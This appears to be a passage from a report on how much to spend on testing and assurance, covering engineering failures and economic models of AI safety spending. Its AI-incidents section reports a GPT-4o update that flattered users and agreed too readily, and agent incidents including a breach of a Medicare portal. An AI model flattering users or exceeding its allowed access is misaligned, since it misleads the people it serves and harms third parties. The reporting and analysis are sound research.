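| Missile | Test missiles planned | After the cut | Failure rate a perfect record would rule out, as planned | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | 159 | 90 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
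| Patriot | 115 | 80 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Roland | 146 | 60 | 2.0% | 4.9% |

The formula treats every firing as a repeat of the same trial, which understates the loss. Some of the canceled Stinger tests were meant to explore the limits of the missile's performance, and Roland's remaining tests provided little evidence about maneuvering targets or electronic jamming. Later tests showed that the Stinger had unresolved problems, although the Army had authorized full production.

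Money was one reason for the cuts. The Army reduced Roland's test firings to stay under a $276 million ceiling. But its operational testers told GAO that time was probably the greater problem, because when development ran late, the date for giving troops the weapon stayed fixed and there was less time for testing. On the Patriot, the Army replaced arctic and tropical trials with limited laboratory work, partly to avoid a year's delay. With other tests also cut, it brought the decision on full production forward by three years.

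GAO also quoted a 1972 government commission on procurement, which found that a weapon's advocates fear a bad test result because it can endanger the program. Extra money for testing does not remove that fear, and it may pay for tests that the advocates make easy.

The EF-111A, a radar-jamming aircraft, shows how a program can pay for tests and get little from them. To save time and money, the Air Force gave one prototype a redesigned tail but no electronics, and the other the electronics but the old tail. It therefore never tested a complete aircraft, or two of them working together. It then moved the second prototype into a combined developmental and operational test before anyone had analyzed the results of the previous test. Much of the operational testing rediscovered faults that crews had already written down.

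The MK-12A is the only case for which GAO reported what waiting would have cost. The Pentagon estimated that a six-month delay to finish the tests would cost about $30 million, and argued that the remaining flights mostly repeated earlier ones. If those flights had a 5 percent chance of exposing a fault that would be expensive to correct after production, waiting was worthwhile only if correcting it then would cost at least $600 million more. At 20 percent, the threshold was $150 million. The decision not to wait may have been right, but GAO objected that nobody had formally assessed the risks or the benefits. It asked for a written statement of risk whenever a program dropped a test, but did not ask for more test money.

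GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight of operational tests had caused few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule, despite the long-standing belief that testers delay programs.

### The Mars missions of 1999

NASA lost an orbiter, a lander and two small probes at Mars between September and December 1999. These are the best-documented losses in which tests were missing because money was short.

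The orbiter and the lander belonged to one project, Mars '98, which cost about $190 million. Mars Pathfinder, a successful lander and rover launched in 1996, had cost about $200 million by itself and carried about a third as much science. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed the losses for NASA, concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30 percent. The launch date, the rocket, the scientific payload and the budget were all fixed, so the project could respond to problems only by taking more risk.

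The most probable cause of the lander's failure is that its software shut off the engines while it was still in the air. When the legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in them could produce a brief false signal of touchdown, which the software kept. Lockheed Martin, the contractor, had tested the deployment of the legs before launch, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signal. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Spaceflight Now reported that in trials of a similar lander in January 2000, the sensors tripped in four out of five deployments.

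The Mars Climate Orbiter failed because of a mistake in units. Ground software reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigators' programs read the numbers as newton-seconds, so each firing appeared 4.45 times weaker than it was. The errors accumulated over nine months, and the spacecraft passed about 57 kilometers above Mars, below the 80 kilometers it needed to survive. The specification required metric units, but the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) found that the developers had not used it properly and that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) likewise attributes the loss to verification that failed to confirm the software met its requirements.

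Engineers had a second chance to find the mistake during the flight. By April 1999, navigators could see that something was wrong with the thruster data. One navigator and a team leader were handling the orbiter in an office that was running three missions, and they raised the problem by email instead of through the formal anomaly-reporting system. More money would have paid for more navigators, but it might not have led anyone to file a formal report.

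The two Deep Space 2 probes were meant to hit the ground at about 200 meters per second and keep working. Managers at NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) agreed to delete an impact test of the complete system from the development plan because of cost and schedule. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), this was an acknowledged risk. The board found four plausible causes for the loss of the probes and couldn't choose between them, so nobody can say whether the test would have saved the mission.

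NASA would have needed to add $57 million to Mars '98 if the project was short by 30 percent of the $190 million it had, or about $81 million if it had only 70 percent of what it needed. Assuming the two missions were worth exactly what they cost, the extra money would have been a good investment if it had raised their chance of success by at least 30 percentage points in the first case or 43 in the second. Counting the launches and the lost science would lower those thresholds. This is not an estimate of the return on testing, because the money would also have gone to design, staff and operations.

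The shortage was partly due to poor communication. JPL's managers believed NASA headquarters would not allow any cost increase, and they presented a positive picture instead of a rigorous account of the risk. Headquarters took this to mean that JPL agreed the budget was workable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had far more money than the Mars project, and the tests it omitted were cheap. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

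Boeing had used a simulator to check whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found in 2019 that these trials reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, the bad sensor also made the pilot's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds, but its trials left out the shaking and warnings that made this hard.

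Adding a false sensor reading to simulator sessions already taking place would have cost almost nothing compared with the losses that followed. By January 2020, Boeing expected the grounding of the aircraft to cost it more than $18 billion, not counting the lives lost.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes why the assumption was not corrected. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had a commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the new model. Many of the people who checked the design for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were Boeing employees, to whom the regulator had delegated the work.

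A larger test budget would have gone to the same organization, which would still have had reason to avoid an unwelcome answer. The 737 MAX lacked a checker who knew how MCAS worked, had no stake in the training promise and could insist on the harder test. Such a checker costs little, but a company can't get the benefit just by spending more on its own test department.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. Commonly cited estimates of the loss, including four scientific satellites, range from about $370 million to $500 million. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, set up by the European Space Agency and the French space agency, traced the accident to software carried over from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

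The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One function, which aligned the unit before launch, served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds because that had once been useful on Ariane 4. During this time it converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit and the resulting error shut the unit down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

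Engineers missed two opportunities to find this on the ground. The supplier could have tested the unit on a turntable with signals that matched Ariane 5's planned flight. It didn't, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, and testing against a specification misses whatever it omits.

The second opportunity came in simulations of the complete flight, which used much of the rocket's real equipment. The project team had planned to include the real units and had chosen the cheaper of two ways to do so, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model instead. The engineers argued that the units had already qualified separately, that the simulator could not send them precise enough signals, that its timing did not match theirs, and that only a model could simulate a breakdown. The board considered these arguments "technically valid"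 but the decision a mistake, because the simulation was supposed to check that the whole system worked together, and that check would have justified some loss of precision.

The board gave no cost for either test. But after the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual flight data, and the board published its report 45 days after the launch. That suggests the testing would have taken weeks of work rather than years, although the investigators knew what they were looking for.

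The board hardly mentioned money in its explanation. The program had spent heavily on protection against random breakdowns, which is why the rocket had two units. Its engineers treated software as correct until proven faulty, so they had no reason to expect both units to fail together. A third unit with the same software would have made the rocket more expensive without removing the fault.

### Starliner and CrowdStrike

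In December 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule launched without a crew for the International Space Station. The capsule set its clock from the wrong data on the launch rocket, so the clock was 11 hours off. As a result, the capsule behaved as if it were at a different stage of the mission, used too much fuel and had to return without docking. While it was still in orbit, engineers found and corrected a second software error that could have damaged it during its return.

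Boeing had tested the mission in segments. Its joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated, just before the wrong time would have affected the flight. Boeing said in early 2020 that a continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that its engineers had thought shorter segments would be more thorough. Even at $100,000 an hour, such a run would have cost about $2.5 million. Boeing set aside $410 million, mostly to repeat the flight. A review by NASA and Boeing led to 80 recommendations, including more integrated testing. NASA officials also admitted that they had not watched the software closely enough. Boeing's fixed-price contract gave it a reason to save on tests, but the company denied that cost had been a factor.

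A much smaller omission in testing at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, led to a much wider failure. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that its software used to recognize a new kind of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

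In its own analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike explained that the file used 21 inputs while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never tried to read it. A fault in a separate program that checked new files let this one pass. The company had relied on that check and on the success of earlier files. It also sent such files to every customer at once, although it released changes to its main program in stages.

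Installing the file on a few ordinary computers first would have taken minutes and would very probably have revealed the crash. CrowdStrike treated these files as data and reserved its more careful process for code. Customers bore most of the loss. A company that weighs only its own losses against the cost of a test will therefore tend to test too little, even if it calculates correctly.

### Which failures money would have prevented

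Only the Mars missions make a strong case for a larger total budget.

| Case | Test left out | Main reason | Would a larger budget have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Repeat of the leg test with correct wiring | Too few people and too little margin | Probably |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | End-to-end test of ground software | Thin staffing, poor training and communication | Partly |
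| Deep Space 2 | Impact test of the complete probe | Cost and schedule | It would have paid for the test, with an unknown result |
| Ariane 5 | Flight simulation with the real unit | Assumption that proven equipment was safe | Probably not |
| 737 MAX | Simulator trial with a failed sensor | Wrong assumption, commercial pressure, weak independence | Probably not |
| Starliner | Continuous run of the mission | Belief that separate segments were enough | Perhaps a little |
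| CrowdStrike | Trial installation and staged release | Trust in an automatic check | Probably not |

In most of the other cases, the organization was already paying for extensive tests, and the missing one would have added little to the cost. Setting an assurance budget as a percentage of spending therefore doesn't ensure that the decisive test is run. Ariane 5, Starliner and the EF-111A had all undergone many tests of separate parts, but the fault lay in how the parts behaved together or in conditions that the tests had left out.

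Money still matters because it pays for time, staff and independence, and people who are short of these have to rely on assumptions. Because of the shortage, the Mars project also lost the experienced people at JPL who might have noticed that it was taking too much risk.

### Why failures are weak evidence

Investigators examine failures closely and seldom look at successes. Suppose 60 of 100 projects skip a test, and 10 percent of projects fail whether they skip it or not. Inquiries into the ten failures will find a skipped test in about six of them. Those six inquiries may blame the omission, although it didn't change the failure rate. GAO's 1979 review suggests that the example is realistic, since five of the six programs it covered had cut or skipped tests, and none of the six was the subject of an accident inquiry.

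The Mars review avoided part of this problem by comparing the three failed missions with three successful ones. Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder had adequate margins and tested rigorously. Deep Space 1, a technology mission, also lacked adequate margins, but NASA reduced its goals and delayed its launch by several months, and it succeeded. The comparison supports the view that margins matter, but the successful missions also had experienced managers or close help from senior ones, and made better use of JPL's experts. Six missions are too few to separate the effects of margins, management and expertise, and the reviewers already knew which missions had succeeded when they judged whether margins had been adequate.

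Hindsight also makes the missing test look cheaper than it was. Before the Mars lander arrived, more than 50 JPL experts listed ways it could fail, including a premature engine shutdown. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them, so they moved on. The later inquiry examined dozens of possible failures. If each of 50 had needed a $1 million test, finding the fatal one in advance would have cost up to $50 million, because nobody knew which it was. The loss should be compared with the cost of that whole search, not just the one test that would have worked.

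This objection has less force against a general test of the complete system, which can reveal faults that nobody has listed. Running Starliner's mission continuously in a test would not have required anyone to suspect the clock. The failure cases support this kind of test most strongly.

The JPL board warned against rejecting every cheap method that the failed missions had used, and recommended improving them instead. If NASA can fly three inexpensive missions for the price of one expensive mission, it may rationally accept that some will fail, so a single loss can't show that the policy was wrong.

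### AI incidents

At least two AI developers have blamed their own tests in published incident reports. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch this, and that none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the scores were good and users in a small trial liked it.

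OpenAI had left flattery out of its release criteria, much as the Ariane partners left the rocket's trajectory out of their specification. OpenAI's managers also gave more weight to numerical scores than to the testers' unease. Money was not the obstacle to testing for flattery, because researchers had published tests for it years earlier.

Anthropic's report of September 2025 concerned quality, not safety. Three faults in the systems that serve its Claude models had worsened some answers for several weeks. The company wrote that its evaluations had not captured the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It planned more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use, where a fault can make a model perform badly even if it passed every test in the laboratory.

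Incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are harder to attribute to failures of testing. OpenAI has disclosed a series of them, including a June 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal. Such an incident could happen because nobody tested for the behavior, because testers saw it and the company accepted the risk, or because a safeguard failed in use. More testing would help in the first case, but in the second the company already had the information, as the Pentagon did when it put the F-22 into full production. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of which tests the developer ran before release, the results, and who decided to go ahead.

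## Economic models of how much to spend

Economists try to work out how much a developer should spend on assurance, which cost records and accident inquiries don't show. They add the spending to the loss the developer can still expect afterward, and find the budget that makes the total smallest. Expected loss is the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. The calculation is easy once someone knows how much each extra dollar of assurance reduces the expected loss, but nobody has measured that for advanced AI.

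### The basic rule

Let a be the amount spent on assurance and L(a) the expected loss that remains after spending it. The developer wants to minimize

a + L(a).

Another dollar of assurance adds a dollar to the first term and reduces the second by −L′(a), the marginal return. If the next dollar avoids more than a dollar of loss, it is worth spending. The best budget, a*, is therefore the point where

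−L′(a*) = 1.

This assumes diminishing returns, meaning each dollar spent prevents less loss than the one before it. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the best budget is zero.

Suppose a system has an expected loss of $100 million without any assurance, and every $10 million of assurance halves whatever loss remains. The loss then falls exponentially:

L(a) = L₀ × e^(−ka),

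where L₀ is $100 million and k is ln 2 divided by $10 million. Setting the marginal return to 1 gives

a* = ln(kL₀) / k,

which is $27.9 million. At that point, $14.4 million of expected loss remains, and removing more of it would cost more than it saves. The table repeats the calculation for other stakes and for better and worse tests.

| Expected loss without assurance | Cost of halving the remaining loss | Best assurance budget | Expected loss that remains |
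|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $27.9 million | $14.4 million |
| $1,000 million | $10 million | $61.2 million | $14.4 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | $19.0 million | $7.2 million |
| $100 million | $25 million | $36.8 million | $36.1 million |
| $100 million | $50 million | $23.6 million | $72.1 million |
| $100 million | $75 million | $0 | $100 million |

Raising the stakes tenfold only about doubles the best assurance budget. The best budget is largest when tests are mediocre. It is small when tests are very good, because they remove most of the loss cheaply, and when they are very poor, because they are hardly worth running. A high assurance budget is therefore no proof that a developer is getting much for its money.

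Development cost doesn't appear in the formula. If one system costs $50 million to build and another costs $500 million, but their stakes and tests are the same, both should get $27.9 million of assurance. Assurance would then be 36 percent of the combined cost for the first system and 5 percent for the second. Development cost can still matter indirectly, since an expensive system may have more parts to check and cost more to replace. A benchmark percentage is useful only to the extent that development cost tracks these factors.

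As in NASA's imaginary software release, the average return can be high even at the point where spending should stop. In the first row, $27.9 million of assurance avoids $85.6 million of loss, or about $3.06 per dollar spent, but the last dollar avoids only one dollar of loss.

Three costs complicate the rule:

- **Repairs.** A test avoids a loss only if someone acts on the result, as the F-22 showed, so L(a) has to include the cost of the fixes.
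- **Delay.** If each dollar of testing also postpones 50 cents of profit, spending should stop when the next dollar avoids $1.50 of loss. The best budget in the first row falls to $22.1 million.
- **Setup.** If the developer must first build a test facility, the first dollars may avoid no loss at all. In the first row, assurance and the remaining loss add up to $42.4 million, which is $57.6 million better than doing nothing. A facility that costs more than that isn't worth building for this system alone.

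### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) applied this rule to a company protecting information such as a customer list. Its well-known result is that, under certain assumptions, the company should never spend more on protection than about 37 percent of its expected loss.

In the model, L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds without further protection, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximize the net benefit:

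[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The best z is again where the next dollar avoids exactly one dollar of loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before, that no finite amount removes the risk completely, and that there are no setup costs. They also assume that the company faces a single threat, can't influence how often attackers try, and cares only about the average result.

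These assumptions alone imply only that the company should spend less than its whole expected loss. To get a tighter limit, Gordon and Loeb chose two families of functions for S:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β describe how productive the spending is. For both families, the best amount is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, so it can't exceed 36.8 percent of the expected loss. An exponential function has the same limit, which is why no budget in the table above exceeds $36.8 million when the expected loss is $100 million.

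The limit is a maximum, and the best amount to spend is often much lower. In the first family with β = 1, the best amount never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a company whose vulnerability is 100 percent should spend $100,000, or 25 percent of its expected loss. A company whose vulnerability is 50 percent should spend $41,421, or 20.7 percent of its expected loss.

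In the second family, very vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. With the same α and L, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a business unit when the news is already close to public. The news could leak in so many ways that monitoring employees would achieve little.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates the same point with an imaginary appliance maker that adds protection a million dollars at a time. A database worth $100 million gets $4 million of protection if its vulnerability is 60 percent, but only $3 million if its vulnerability is 80 percent. The more vulnerable database gets less because the first few million dollars are assumed to work especially well on the most vulnerable databases, which leaves less vulnerability for later spending to remove.

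### Cases that break the 37 percent limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit held for every function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it doesn't. He considered threats that a company can eliminate completely by spending some amount b:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero above it.

Suppose the expected loss is $100 million, b is also $100 million, and k is 2. In millions of dollars, the total cost is z + 100 × (1 − z/100)², which is smallest when z is 50, half the expected loss. Willemson showed that the best amount to spend can come arbitrarily close to 50 percent of the expected loss for functions that satisfy all the original conditions. If the curve's second derivative is allowed to jump, which has little practical meaning, the best amount can approach 100 percent. Returns then hardly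 diminish, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too.

Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples. In one of Hausken's functions, spending achieves little until it reaches a useful scale. Others have since proved that the 37 percent limit holds for a much wider range of functions than the original two, but a budget holder would have to know the shape of the curve to rely on it.

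The best amount to spend also depends on whether attackers respond to defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and who may switch abruptly from a full attack to none. A defender may then do best by spending as much as the entire potential loss, because spending slightly less might not deter the attacker at all. This matters for AI safeguards because people who want to misuse a model look for whatever the developer left unprotected. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original Gordon-Loeb model to attacks that come in bursts.

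The 37 percent is a share of expected loss, not of the development budget. If an AI system costs $1 billion to develop and has an expected loss of $100 million, the limit is $36.8 million, or 3.7 percent of development cost. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, because few people would treat a small chance of ruin as equivalent to its expected loss. They expected a risk-averse company to spend more.

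### Why developers spend too little

A developer that follows the basic rule will still spend too little if other people bear part of the loss, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has $10 billion of assets. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million. If each $10 million spent on assurance halves the remaining risk, the best budget is $27.9 million for the developer and $61.2 million for society. Spending the extra $33 million would prevent about $130 million of expected harm.

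Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay the full damages. The gap can arise even if the company is rich. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The victim of a fake intimate image, for example, may have no practical way to recover the cost from whoever made the model.

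A second reason for underspending is that rivals can copy safety research. Suppose a new way of testing models costs $30 million to invent and would save each of five developers $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, although each would prefer to let the others pay. This argument applies most strongly to general methods and hardly at all to a company's tests of its own model, because a rival can't use those results in place of its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that a serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company's precautions also protect its competitors.

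Competition is a third reason developers may spend too little on assurance. Suppose another month of testing would avoid $50 million of harm, $20 million of which would fall on the developer. The delay would postpone $10 million of profit and send $25 million of business to a rival. For society, the month is worth $50 million and costs only $10 million, since the rival gains most of what the developer loses. But the developer would lose $35 million to avoid $20 million of harm to itself, so it releases the model. It would wait if it were liable for all the harm or had no rival.

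*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the advantage of beating competitors. In earlier models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the value of arriving first weakens safety incentives, and splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

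Competition doesn't always lead to a race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, where going beyond what is currently safe risks a disaster for both. If the danger is low enough, no equilibrium keeps both firms at a safe pace permanently. If it is high enough, fear of the disaster rules out constant racing, and the firms are more willing to slow down if they also bear some of society's losses. Faster progress in safety doesn't necessarily end the race.

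Customers can also push developers toward safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model incur costs when it is unsafe, so the model's provider can charge more for a safer one. More competition among those companies generally raises safety investment. The paper's analysis assumes identical companies. The incentive covers only harms that cost these companies money, so it gives a developer good reason to stop an AI model from inventing facts in a customer's documents, but much less reason to prevent a terrorist from using it.

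### Whether insurance could close the gap

If developers had to insure against the full harm they might cause, insurers would have a reason to care about the developers' testing. Suppose an insurer can observe how much assurance a developer does and sets the premium equal to the expected harm that remains. The developer would then minimize the sum of its assurance costs and its premium, which is the same sum that society wants to minimize. In the example above, it would spend $61.2 million.

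The result depends on what the insurer can observe. If the premium is the same however much the developer tests, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to test. Economists call this moral hazard. If the policy makes the developer pay a tenth of any loss, the developer's best budget is $27.9 million, the same as without insurance.

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance could do more good than harm for frontier AI, but only if governments intervene. Insurers can inspect a developer, price its risks individually, refuse coverage and fund safety research that benefits all their clients. Trout expects this to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for bad products. He proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized,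 jointly owned insurer. He would bar developers from using an insurer they own alone, because they would then be supervising their own risk.

Trout also cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, checked compliance only superficially, or encouraged clients to hide information. An AI insurer would have few past losses to base prices on and would need enough capital to pay for a disaster. Insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so the largest risks need a different calculation.

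### Charles Jones's model of existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

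In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which arrives after T years. Spending lowers the risk exponentially, as in the worked example, but part of the risk remains no matter how much they spend.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% | Assumed |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% | Assumed |
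| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% | Assumed |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 | Assumed |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | Figures that US agencies use for safety rules |

Jones first works out people's willingness to pay (WTP) to remove the removable part of the risk:

1. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live has a life valued at $10 million. Ten years later, 30 years are left, valued at $7.5 million.
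2. Discounted at about 1 percent a year, that is worth roughly 120 years of consumption today.
3. Half of a 1 percent risk can be removed, so the WTP is 120 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60 percent of a year's GDP. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal.

He then approximates the best share of GDP to spend each year:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT).

The second term is large when spending is ineffective or has little time to work. In the baseline, the formula gives 0.60 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.40, or 40 percent of GDP. The approximation is not valid for a share that large, because it ignores most of the diminishing returns and the growing hardship of cutting consumption. Solving the model exactly gives 15.8 percent. With a 0.5 percent risk, the approximation gives 10 percent and the exact solution is 8.3 percent.

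In Jones's results, as in the worked example, the best share rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, and 15.8 percent if that would remove 50 percent. The share falls to 12.5 percent if a year's GDP would remove 80 percent, because less spending is then enough. These results ignore future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5 percent.

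Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year (roughly $290 billion for the US) is justified in most scenarios, and he kept that conclusion when the paper appeared as a book chapter.

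Spending nothing is best in his model if

ξT × WTP < 1.

In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. Zero spending is therefore right when the risk is small and hard to reduce.

### A problem with the percentages

The percentages in Jones's March 2025 version seem too high for his own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but eliminating the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. Under the basic rule, spending should never exceed the whole expected loss. The equation appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

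Counting the cost in every year reduces optimal spending in the baseline case to zero. Spending a full year's GDP would halve the removable risk, so the first dollar would avoid only about 0.69 × 0.6 = 42 cents of loss. Raising the risk to 5 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the corrected result to about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

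His simpler argument at the start of the paper doesn't have this problem. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. This is the most that people should pay to remove all of the risk, and the right amount depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

With the baseline risk and value of life, spending 1 percent of GDP, or $290 billion, for one year is worthwhile if it removes at least 1.7 percent of the removable risk, which would lower the chance of extinction by about one in 12,000. That may well be possible, particularly if the first few billion dollars reduce risk much more than Jones's exponential curve implies. But nobody has measured how much that spending would change the probability of extinction, or even the probability itself. The value of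 life is the only important input with much evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from small risks to individuals.

### Gan's model of a developer's compute

Jones's model covers a whole economy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies how one AI developer should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research here means any work that makes models less likely to cause harm, so it includes building safer models as well as assurance.

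The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, from when AI can do a programmer's job to when it outperforms the top human experts. At the start, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The catastrophe it models is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Two kinds of danger add up during the period. One accumulates every month that a model of a given capability exists, and the other comes with each advance in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). In the baseline, a month of safety research at the original 5 percent share cuts later danger by about 8 percent. If H is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

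P = 1 − e^(−H).

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or capability research. Taking it from customers makes their service worse but doesn't delay anything. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also prolongs exposure to the existing models and makes customers wait for better ones. Gan imagines a regulator that minimizes the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

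| How customers' compute goes to safety | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Gradual reduction | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

Spending early works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the later danger. Customers also lose less from early cuts, when the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. Changing the share once achieves most of the benefit of reducing it gradually.

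If the initial probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 13.8 percent. In both headline results, from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent, the total danger, H, falls by about 49 percent. The results differ because Gan assumes a different starting probability in each.

In the baseline, customers should give up compute for assurance and capability research should not, provided that the compute released when the research ends can serve customers immediately. If it can't, slowing research harms customers less, so research should give up some compute too. Research should also contribute if it initially uses more than about 64 percent of the developer's compute.

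### What Gan's results assume

Gan doesn't calculate how much safety research is worth buying. He chooses the 11.5 percent limit on lost service and uses the model to find the best plan within it. When he allows a loss of 34.5 percent, the best plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 33.9 percent, and a loss of 69.1 percent lowers it to 21.1 percent. Returns diminish, with each percentage point of lost service cutting the probability by about 2.1 points at first, then 0.7 and finally 0.4. Deciding where to stop would require a price for both the lost service and the catastrophe, but Gan's index of service has no dollar value.

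The reduction in risk also follows largely from judgments that Gan puts into the model about quantities nobody has measured. The 75 percent probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the risk is 40 percent if developers must make a convincing case for safety before they proceed. Gan interprets this as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. He also assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share.

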